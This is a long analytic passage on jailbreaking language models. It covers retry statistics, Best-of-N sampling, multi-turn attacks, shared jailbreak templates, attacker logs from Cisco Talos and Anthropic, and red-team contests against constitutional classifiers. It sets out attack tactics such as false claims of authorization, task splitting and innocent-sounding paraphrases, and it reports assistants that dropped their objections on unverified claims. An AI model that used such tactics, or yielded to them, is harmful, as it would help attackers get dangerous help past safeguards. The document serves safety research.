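An attacker can also send a short request repeatedly, which lengthens the search without making the prompt more complex. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the retry formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

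The formula works for a single request but can go badly wrong when someone applies it to the average success rate of many requests. In the past-tense experiment on GPT-4o, for example, 57% of requests succeeded after one rewording and 88% after up to 20. If every request had had a 57% chance on each attempt, about 92% would have succeeded within three attempts and practically all of them within 20.

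The likely reason for the shortfall is that some requests were much harder than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 requests had a 91% chance per attempt and the other 40 had a 6% chance. The average would be 57% after one attempt and 88% after 20, as in the experiment. This split is hypothetical and others would fit too, but any that fits must include requests on which a single attempt rarely works. The easy requests mostly didn't need the extra attempts.

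The same thing happens on newer models. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran scripted conversations of two to six turns up to ten times each on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. According to one of their two judges, 74.8% of the conversations succeeded on the first run, 85.7% within five runs and 88.4% within ten. If each run of every conversation independently had a 74.8% chance of success, 99.9% of the conversations would have succeeded within five runs.

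### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) introduced Best-of-N sampling, an attack that relies on many repeated attempts. A program makes random surface changes to a request, such as altering its capitalization, and keeps sending new versions until one gets a harmful answer. With 10,000 versions per request, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

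Success rose with the number of versions along a curve close to a power law. The retry formula implies much faster improvement, with the failure rate for each request shrinking exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined the data for 159 harmful requests and found that the failure rate for each request did shrink exponentially. The slower curve appeared only in the average over all the requests.

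A simple case shows how this can happen. If the chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

After nine attempts, 10% of the requests have not succeeded, and after 99, 1% have not. If every request instead had a 50% chance per attempt, only 0.2% would be left after nine. The easy requests succeed early, so hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after *k* attempts falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−*b*</sup> if and only if the density of requests with a per-attempt success chance *p* near 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

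Llama 3 8B was an exception, as its success rate rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation. Every request succeeded on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that the power law eventually breaks down for any finite set of requests. The hardest request determines the average failure rate once nearly all the others have succeeded, and the average then follows that request's exponential curve. A larger set follows the power law for longer. A forecast that extends the power law too far will therefore underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds on a given set.

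Best-of-N uses a simple program, but its prompts are less simple because the random changes make the text messier and can make it statistically unusual. The attack therefore combines a very large number of attempts with some surface complexity, and its headline success rates don't show how much each contributes. Separating the two effects would require also sending the unaltered request 10,000 times. Repeating unaltered requests can work surprisingly well with only fifty tries, as the earlier test of Llama 2 showed.

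The judge's errors also add up over so many tries. If it independently flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 tries at each.

### Conversations that build up over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation. The early messages might ask for background information or set up a harmless-looking task, and the harmful purpose becomes clear only later, if at all. Refusal training that works on single messages may fail here because no single message needs to contain the whole request.

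For *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
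| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often than single-turn attacks on most of these models, but much less often on the two from Amazon. In an earlier Cisco test of eight open models, described by VentureBeat, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often on every model, by margins from 10 percentage points to more than 70.

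These gaps don't isolate the effect of adding turns, because the single prompts and the conversations seem to have covered different requests, and the single prompts used attack techniques of their own. Conley and Chang describe their results as comparative rather than causal. The two Grok rows can be compared more directly because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of the multi-turn attacks.

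In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversations gradually. The 88% success rate in the article's headline is probably not the rate for questions about biological weapons, because it matches the overall result for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May report. The July result is still worrying because five turns is an ordinary length for a conversation and developers guard this subject especially carefully.

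Song and colleagues looked more directly at whether messages that seem harmless alone can add up to a jailbreak. They grouped harmful requests by topic and compared single-message attacks with their scripted conversations. In the five topics where single messages succeeded least often, six-turn conversations had success rates up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

That comparison favors the conversations in two ways. A different program wrote the single messages, so the writing quality may differ as well as the number of turns. The team had also built its collection by testing candidate conversations on several models, keeping those that often worked and rewriting or discarding the rest. Two of the judges it used for that selection later scored the results.

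Some of the scores are also unreliable. When people checked a sample of answers from one small DeepSeek model, they agreed with one of the judges only 13% of the time. They agreed with the other judge more often, but it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless answers. Agreement was much higher for GPT-4.1 mini, at 79% for one judge and 91% for the other.

The conversations in *MultiBreak* show that the final text of an attack can be simple. They are short and follow a fixed script, so the attacker doesn't have to react to the model's answers. The work went into training three language models to write the scripts and testing the results, and a user who copied a script would have to do almost none of it.

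### Persistence without escalation

Polite persistence means asking again after a refusal without changing the request much. Gradual escalation starts with something harmless and moves towards the harmful request in steps. Both take several turns, so their effects can't be distinguished from an overall multi-turn success rate.

Cisco's report tested five strategies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026): role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting the task into pieces, and gradual escalation. Role-play had the highest average success rate (29.9%) and gradual escalation the lowest (20.0%). Escalation is the best-known multi-turn attack, but here it was no more successful than reframing a refused request. The model mattered far more than the strategy, since the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart within each strategy.

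Reframing involves more than persistence, because the attacker changes the wording or the stated purpose. A test of persistence alone would repeat the same request in one conversation and compare the result with the same number of attempts in fresh conversations. It is hard to guess which would succeed more often. An earlier refusal might act as an example and make another refusal more likely, just as examples of compliance in a many-shot prompt make compliance more likely. But repetition might also lead the model to give the user's wishes more weight.

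There is better evidence that starting with an easier request helps. In the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, compliance rose most when the model first answered an easier, related request. This is the shortest form of escalation, with one step and no argument after a refusal.

A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect persistence, because only the conversation as a whole gets longer.

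### Conversations condensed into one prompt

If a multi-turn attack works because of the back-and-forth, it should stop working when the model's replies are removed. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which people had successfully jailbroken a model. They mechanically combined the user's messages from each conversation into a single structured prompt and sent it to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier.

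The condensed prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by as much as 17.5 percentage points. On average, they used fewer than half as many tokens. These attacks, at least, evidently didn't need to lead the model through the conversation one reply at a time.

The claim that one prompt works better than a conversation is weaker. Ha and colleagues tried three single-prompt formats for each conversation and based their combined score on whichever did best, while the original conversation got one try. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. The three formats share most of their text, so the advantage from extra attempts was probably smaller, but it could account for some or all of the 17.5-point difference.

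The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because their writers had been responding to a different model and couldn't adapt to the new model's replies in the test. Marx and Dunaiski's experiment with African languages suggests that this matters, since success rose when a person continued the conversation live.

Condensing a conversation into a single prompt also doesn't remove the work of finding the attack. Professional testers produced the 537 conversations over dozens of sessions, and the study included only those that succeeded. The condensed prompts need no further turns and little computation, so the back-and-forth may be unnecessary for delivering an attack, but it may still be very useful for discovering one.

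### Unequal budgets

Suppose a plain request and an encoded version of it each have a 5% chance of success per attempt. If a researcher tries the plain request once and the encoded version 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 5% for the plain request and 64% for the encoded version. The encoding will look much more effective, but the difference comes entirely from the extra attempts. Giving those attempts to the plain request instead would make plain wording look better for the same reason.

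*MT-JailBench* shows how large this problem is in practice. It ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two sets of limits. The first allowed up to 50 messages to the target model per request and kept each attack's original retry rules. The second allowed at most 10 messages per request and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The study also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

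| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 messages | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack is more than three times as successful as Crescendo, a gradual escalation attack, in the first column, but Crescendo is well ahead in the last. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell only slightly with a smaller budget, but fell sharply when the other two judges had to agree. Crescendo did best under the strict conditions on the other three target models.

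The smaller budget mainly hurt Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which depend on being able to backtrack, switch to another approach or restart. They lost between 12 and 36 percentage points across the four target models, while Crescendo changed by at most five points in either direction.

The study then started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with the equivalent from another attack. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. The two attacks that did best overall, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message in response to the model's last reply. The rules for revising a failed message, and for deciding when to retry or give up, had smaller effects. Combining the strongest components produced an attack that beat both of the attacks they came from on 19 of 21 models.

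Elaborate planning mattered less. X-Teaming draws on a pool of distinct strategies that a language model prepares in advance, while Crescendo has one fixed strategy and relies on random variation in how it writes the messages. With enough full runs, the two ways of writing messages reached about the same success rate, and Crescendo's reached it sooner.

Giving every attack the same budget requires choosing what to count. A many-shot attack might use one prompt of 70,000 tokens, while Best-of-N might send 10,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens in total. Best-of-N would then use 10,000 times as many attempts but only about seven times as many tokens. Neither count includes the hours a skilled person spends developing a conversation, which may be the largest part of the effort.

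## Records of what ordinary users and criminals type

Researchers choose the prompts in their experiments, so the results show which prompts can work but not which ones people use. Several teams have instead studied text that other people wrote, including chat logs, prompts shared on forums, volunteers' attempts and files that criminals left exposed.

### Two million conversations

Creo and colleagues assembled the largest collection, 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. About nine in ten come from LMSYS and WildChat, which contain chats by the general public. The others include conversations from a website that invited people to share their "wildest" chats, and logs from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024.

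The team sorted the conversations by automated toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1. It labeled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the assistant's text scored at least 0.5, an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's text did, and normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations.

For the main analysis, the team took up to 10,000 conversations of each kind from each dataset, 103,981 in all, and calculated 12 measures of complexity for the users' messages. These included length, readability, vocabulary variety, compressibility and the probability a small language model assigned to the text.

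With so many messages, even a trivial difference between groups is statistically significant. The researchers therefore relied on a measure of the size of a difference, Cliff's delta. If *X* is the score of a random message from one group and *Y* the score of a random message from another, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y).$$

Delta is 1 if every message in the first group outscores every message in the second, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. The team treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

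Comparing three pairs of groups on twelve measures gave 36 deltas, which averaged 0.016. Ignoring ties, a delta of that size means that a message from the first group scores higher than one from the second 50.8% of the time. The average understates the differences because positive and negative ones cancel out, but most of the individual differences were small too. Only three exceeded 0.15, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

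| Measure | Cliff's delta | In random pairs, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.20 | The jailbreak message is longer 60% of the time |
| Type-token ratio | −0.18 | The jailbreak message has less varied vocabulary 59% of the time |
| Compression ratio | −0.16 | The jailbreak message is more repetitive 58% of the time |

These three differences may well all reflect length. Longer texts reuse more words and contain more repetition that a compressor can exploit, and in this data both ratios tended to fall as length rose.

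Length and compression differed more between datasets than between jailbreaks and other conversations. The two DEF CON contests differed most, with an absolute delta of 0.45 for length and 0.39 for compression. The contests drew on the same community a year apart, so the gap may reflect their rules or how the organisers recorded the conversations.

Creo and colleagues looked for changes over time in WildChat, the largest dataset with dates. Users' messages barely changed in complexity (an average delta of −0.025) or toxicity (−0.04). The assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed that way, which they attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

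They conclude that human-written jailbreaks have reached a practical ceiling of complexity, and warn that researchers who publish more sophisticated attacks could upset the balance. The evidence for a ceiling is thin. It rests partly on the finding that none of the measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. But the two alternatives the team tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no maximum either. All the conversations date from before 2025, so they can't show what people type to current models.

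### Problems with the toxicity score

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its outcome, but their sorting rule also requires toxic text from the user. If someone politely asks for dangerous instructions and gets them, the conversation counts as normal. The instructions might not be scored as toxic either, because Detoxify, the program that scored most of the datasets, detects abusive language such as insults, threats and obscenity. The rule also counts a user who trades insults with a willing chatbot as a successful jailbreaker.

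The rule also misses the attacks most relevant to this question. A request in Base64 or a cipher contains no readable toxic words, so the conversation would count as normal unless something else in it was toxic. The study could hardly have found that successful jailbreaks use ciphers, even if many of them did.

Prompts that people share as jailbreaks are rarely very toxic. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected such prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites for *Do Anything Now*. In an early version of the paper, they scored 666 of the prompts with Google's Perspective tool. The average was 0.150, compared with 0.066 for regular prompts from the same places. Given that average, at most 30% of the jailbreak prompts can have scored 0.5 or more. Perspective and Detoxify aren't interchangeable, and a user would normally add a harmful question to the shared prompt, which might raise the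 score. Even so, Creo and colleagues' rule probably misses a large share of the prompts that jailbreakers themselves call jailbreaks.

Cliff's delta can also miss rare but extreme attacks. If 10% of jailbreak messages were ciphers stranger than any normal message, and the other 90% were like normal messages, delta would be only 0.10. The team also measured each message separately, so a bizarre opening prompt followed by nine short follow-up questions would add one odd message and nine ordinary ones to the jailbreak group.

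The objection to the toxicity rule mostly doesn't apply to the comparison between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, because both categories required toxic text from the user. The two differed negligibly on all 12 measures, so among people who wrote openly toxic messages, those who got toxic replies didn't write noticeably more complex messages than those who didn't. The comparison mixes models that may have differed in how readily they refused, so it doesn't show that complexity never helped.

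The study also found tens of thousands of conversations in which the model gave toxic replies to text that was mostly statistically ordinary. In some of them, the model may have had no reason to refuse. In the rest, a detector that looks for complex prompts would have found little to flag.

### Jailbreak prompts that people share

For the final version of *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

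The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as the regular prompts, and they tended to get longer from month to month. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. These three peaks are weak evidence that attackers added text as the old prompts stopped working.

These prompts were long but not encoded. Shen and colleagues describe the main families by their use of personas, fictional worlds, invented privileges and claims that the usual rules don't apply. Prompts in the most widespread family, which was built on a simple persona, averaged 426 tokens, and those in a version that added several other tactics averaged 934. When the team mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game.

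Some of them worked very well on the models then available, and five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the models answered many of the test questions on subjects such as legal opinions and political lobbying without any jailbreak. On some of those subjects, the jailbreak prompts lowered the success rate, because a model given an elaborate persona sometimes declined a question it would otherwise have answered.

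Fixed prompts also become less effective over time. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, although modest rewording restored much of the best prompts' effectiveness.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer shared prompts work better. They combined 448 jailbreak prompts from similar sites with 161 harmful questions and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, an early Google model. People then rated the answers from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer). The last column of the table shows the average rating of the best of five answers to each question.

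| Type of prompt | Number | Average tokens | Answers that weren't refusals | Average best rating, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised purpose, such as research | 10 | 47 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Unusual format for the answer | 42 | 156 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Role-play | 141 | 305 | 24% | 0.83 |
| Combination of strategies | 37 | 397 | 29% | 0.95 |
| Simulation of another AI system | 218 | 434 | 27% | 0.91 |

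The longer types of prompt did slightly better. Prompts that simulated another AI system avoided refusal 27% of the time. Those that disguised their purpose were about a ninth as long and avoided refusal 21% of the time, although that figure is uncertain because there were only ten of them. The least successful of the five types, and the closest to encoding, asked for answers in an unusual form, such as computer code or a playful made-up language.

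Across individual prompts, the correlation between length and success on ChatGPT was about 0.21, so length would account for only about 4% of the variation in success. The team excluded prompts that forum users had voted down, so the correlation might differ in a collection with more failures.

Yu and colleagues also tested shorter versions of the most effective prompt. Deleting some of its instructions cut its success rate by nearly half, but wording the same instructions more briefly lowered it much less, so at least some of the prompt's length was unnecessary.

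### A measure that combines length and surprise

Burden and colleagues combine length and strangeness in one number, conversational complexity. It uses the sum of negative log probabilities described earlier, but takes account of the conversation so far. If the user's messages are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is everything that either side wrote before message *i*, then

$$CC = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(u_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

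The result, in bits, is roughly the size to which an ideal compressor using the same language model could shrink the user's side of the conversation. An unexpected message adds many more bits than a predictable follow-up question.

The team first tried the measure on a well-known February 2023 conversation in which the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose drew disturbing statements from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Complexity jumped when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self" and stayed high afterwards. But any abrupt change of subject can cause such a jump, so a jump alone isn't a sign of an attack.

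They also analyzed about 40,000 conversations from a 2022 dataset in which people had deliberately tried to get harmful output from four kinds of language model. They compared the most harmful fifth with the least harmful fifth. The most harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. Complexity correlated with length at 0.949, so the complexity measure mostly reflected how much the user had typed.

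Harmful and harmless conversations differed most clearly in length and complexity with the model that had no safety training. A classifier given only a conversation's length and complexity scored 0.818 at telling the two apart for that model, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.622 for a model trained on human feedback and 0.455 for a model that generated several answers and filtered out harmful ones, but the data included only 22 clearly harmful conversations with the filtered model.

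A model without safety training has no refusal training to get past, so attackers can't have needed complexity for that. Perhaps longer conversations gave them more chances to get something harmful. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to assume that harmful conversations are more complex because jailbreaks require it.

Burden and colleagues argue that the simplest harmful conversations matter most, because anyone might have them. They propose to measure a model's risk by

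$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{C} 2^{-CC(C)}\cdot \text{Harm}(C),$$

where the sum covers all possible conversations *C*. Each additional bit of complexity halves a conversation's weight. The simplest harmful conversation took 43.7 bits with the untrained model and 73.5 bits with the one that filtered its answers, which makes its weight nearly a billion times smaller. Part of that gap may be an accident of sample size, since the simplest of 22 conversations will usually be less simple than the simplest of a thousand.

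The formula is based on the assumption that complex messages are extremely rare, which is reasonable if each user has to invent them, but users can also copy them. At two bits per token, a 555-token prompt from a jailbreak website would take 1,110 bits and have a weight of practically zero, although anyone could paste it into a chatbot in a few seconds. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for people who write complex prompts on purpose. The final version of their study appeared in *EPJ Data Science* in November 2025, but the conversations in it are too old to provide much evidence about current models.

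### Novices and experts with the same request

Collections of prompts leave out most of the failed attempts. To observe the whole process, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people and asked them all to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers called the half who had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 "novices" and the other half "experts". Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

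Asking directly failed for the 39 of 46 novices and the 11 experts who tried it. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, but these also failed.

Many novices came up with strategies that already existed online, apparently without knowing about them. Some prompts gave the request a protective purpose, such as keeping someone safe, and every participant who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The prompts were a few sentences of plain English with nothing encoded.

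Experts still did better than novices. They got detailed answers more often and tended to succeed in more ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Most experts imitated well-known jailbreaks, and the novices' prompts were more varied. Access to ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Seven participants believed more complex prompts would work better and had ChatGPT make theirs longer and harder to follow, which worked in at least one case.

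The researchers later built a program that rewrote each failed prompt from the study for up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of the 766 prompts into successful jailbreaks. The 37 that never worked were direct requests of one or two sentences. This suggests that a request to GPT-3.5 needed some pretext, although the pretext could be short.

The study shows that people without special knowledge could find a plain jailbreak, but it is weak evidence about how easily they could do so today. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a fake news story is a mild request that a novelist or teacher might make for good reasons. Participants also rated their own expertise, and nearly two-thirds were between 18 and 25.

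### Why the samples give different pictures

Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts got longer during 2023, while Creo and colleagues found no rise in complexity. Both findings can be right because the two groups counted different things.

Jailbreak prompts shared on websites are usually templates, written to work with any question a stranger adds. They often include a persona, a set of rules, and instructions for what to do if the model refuses. Someone with a single request needs only a pretext that suits it, as the volunteers' short prompts show. Collections of shared prompts therefore probably overstate the length of a typical jailbreak.

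The two kinds of record also measure popularity differently. If a thousand people paste the same template into a chatbot, it appears once in a collection of distinct prompts and up to a thousand times in chat logs. A few enthusiasts can also change a collection without affecting the logs much. In Shen and colleagues' data, about 79% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only once, but 28 accounts kept refining and sharing theirs for more than 100 days.

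The comparison groups also differ. Shen and colleagues' regular prompts averaged about 370 tokens, because people had written those to share too. The jailbreak templates would look even longer compared with everyday chat messages. In the early version of the paper, jailbreaks from Reddit averaged 502 tokens and regular prompts from Reddit averaged 179, a ratio of 2.8.

In all of these studies, harmful or successful prompts tended to be somewhat longer. None shows that ordinary users rely heavily on ciphers or gibberish, but Creo and colleagues' method would have missed most ciphers, and Yu and colleagues collected only prompts that read naturally.

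### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Most people in these samples were curious, bored or taking part in research. Criminals have more to gain from a jailbreak, so they might put more work into disguising their requests. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from criminals and other hackers. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store these logs on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

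Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most often, users claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the system they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a hacking competition or part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find security flaws. Some split a project into tasks that looked harmless on their own, or described attacks in neutral words.

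In one exchange, written entirely in ordinary language, a man running a bulk email operation asked an assistant whether his plan was legal. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up with his company, and described the plan as close to phishing. He replied that they were former users of his site. This unverified claim was enough for the assistant to drop its objection and offer an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

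Models did refuse in some of the other cases. One assistant built an attack tool for a user who said he was testing his own network, then began to object when his requests made the real targets clear. Another attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a commercial model before switching to one without safety training. Some novices who said they were hunting for bugs faced repeated demands for proof of authorization. Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection, but it doesn't report how many requests the models refused or answered, so the logs can't provide an attack success rate.

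These logs come from attackers who were careless enough to expose their own files, and more careful attackers may also disguise their prompts more carefully. The logs also come from coding tools, so they provide little evidence of how people ask chatbots for other kinds of harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon.

The main limitation is that many of the requests had legitimate uses. Security professionals scan networks, write exploits and test passwords every day, and they too tell the model they have permission. If the claim is true, the model should usually help. Talos often couldn't tell whether a user was working for a client or had made up a story to get past the safeguards. Axios quotes Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, as saying models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living. A claim of permission can't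 make a request for a nerve agent look routine in the same way. The logs therefore show that plain language is often enough when the harm depends on who is asking, but they don't show what it takes when a request is harmful whoever makes it.

Some of these operations used plain wording but had complex setups that took a lot of work to build and wouldn't be visible in any single prompt. One hacking toolkit used more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles and 15 sets of instructions for different stages of an attack. No agent had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that any of them refused. Other users stored claims of authorization in files that the assistant read at the start of each session, so they didn't have to repeat the claims.

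### Threat reports from Anthropic

AI developers can see attackers' conversations without relying on leaks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, broke into a handful, and used Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

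These operators were well-resourced professionals, but their method, as Anthropic describes it, was much like the one in the Talos logs. They posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic calls the pretence role-play, but it was closer to a cover story than to the nested fictions that researchers test. The pretence worked long enough to launch the campaign, which Anthropic eventually detected because the activity was so sustained.

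Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and political influence campaigns. It describes what the attackers did in much more detail than how they worded their requests. The clearest example of wording comes from a Russian-speaking user who ran a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. He used Claude to help score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged this, he gave the criterion a neutral label and kept using it. When Claude refused outright to name real people as militants, he switched to writing that relied on anonymous sources.

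Many influence campaigns no longer relied on individual prompts. Anthropic describes instruction files that users reused almost unchanged across hundreds of sessions, as some of the attackers in the Talos logs did.

Only one case of misuse in the 2026 report, which involved copying a model's abilities, concerned Claude Fable or the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. Attackers may also have had less access to the models, or may have used them without being caught, so the lack of other cases doesn't show that plain pretexts fail on stronger models.

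Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says that they aren't typical. It can also report only on users it has caught. Another of its analyses covers 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators identified them. If encoded conversations are harder for the safeguards to read, all of the company's reports will under-represent them.

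The Talos logs have a different bias, because they depend on attackers' mistakes rather than on a developer's ability to detect misuse. Yet in both sources, attackers mainly use the same two tactics. They falsely claim to be doing legitimate work, and they split an attack into tasks that look harmless. This agreement makes it more likely that hackers rely on plain language, at least when they ask for help that a security professional might also want.

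## Red-team contests against systems guarded by content classifiers

Hackers can often pass off a harmful request as routine security work, but someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon has fewer innocent explanations. Some AI companies guard those subjects with content classifiers as well as refusal training, so a jailbreak has to get past both. Anthropic has run contests that pay outsiders to try. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses is called red teaming.

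### How input and output classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic's first contest tested. The system used two classifiers, both language models with extra training in judging content. The input classifier checked the user's prompt, and the output classifier checked the chatbot's answer.

Chatbots show users each answer as they write it, so the output classifier had to check answers before they were complete. At every token, it used the text so far to estimate the probability that the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

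The output classifier did not use the prompt. This helps against many-shot prompts and optimized suffixes, because the harmful answer is usually in ordinary language however strange the prompt is. But a user can ask for the answer in code, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or make the answer unreadable to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

To create training data, the team wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote prompts and answers on each subject, and the team added translations, paraphrases and versions that used known types of jailbreak. This directly addresses mismatched generalization because the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.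 In later tests, larger classifiers caught more attacks, as did those trained on more data or more kinds of disguise.

### Anthropic's first contest

Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the contest, about 26 hours each, but the estimate relies partly on their own reports and may be too high.

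The participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method worked on. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of details taken from the answers of a model without refusal training. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average score.

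None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the model without refusal training gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all of their reports combined. One report that had seemed to succeed completely relied on a software fault that let through a little more text after the output classifier flagged an answer.

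The result depended partly on the choice of questions. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest. A contest that used only the easier questions might well have produced a universal jailbreak against the same classifiers.

Participants tried many kinds of attack, including role-play, gradual escalation, encodings and text hidden in images. The best reports mainly relied on two simpler methods: paraphrasing the question in innocent-sounding words, and getting a very long answer, which was more likely to include details on the grader's list. No successful attack used many-shot prompts or "God-Mode", a well-known jailbreak template, although both can work on models without classifiers.

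### Paraphrases that changed the question

Plain wording seemed to work better than disguised wording, but many of the paraphrases no longer asked the original question. For example, someone trying to get a restaurant's secret tomato sauce recipe might ask for a long essay on tomato sauces instead. The essay would probably include several of the right ingredients, so a grader that counts ingredients might pass it, even though a cook still couldn't reproduce the sauce.

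Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this when they ran a random 10% of the contest queries with different safeguards. The table gives the share of queries that got a passing answer.

| Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, only 16% of queries got a passing answer. The researchers attribute this to participants changing the meaning of their questions to avoid the classifiers. The sample probably also included quick tests, the opening messages of longer conversations and encoded prompts that the model couldn't read, so the 16% doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

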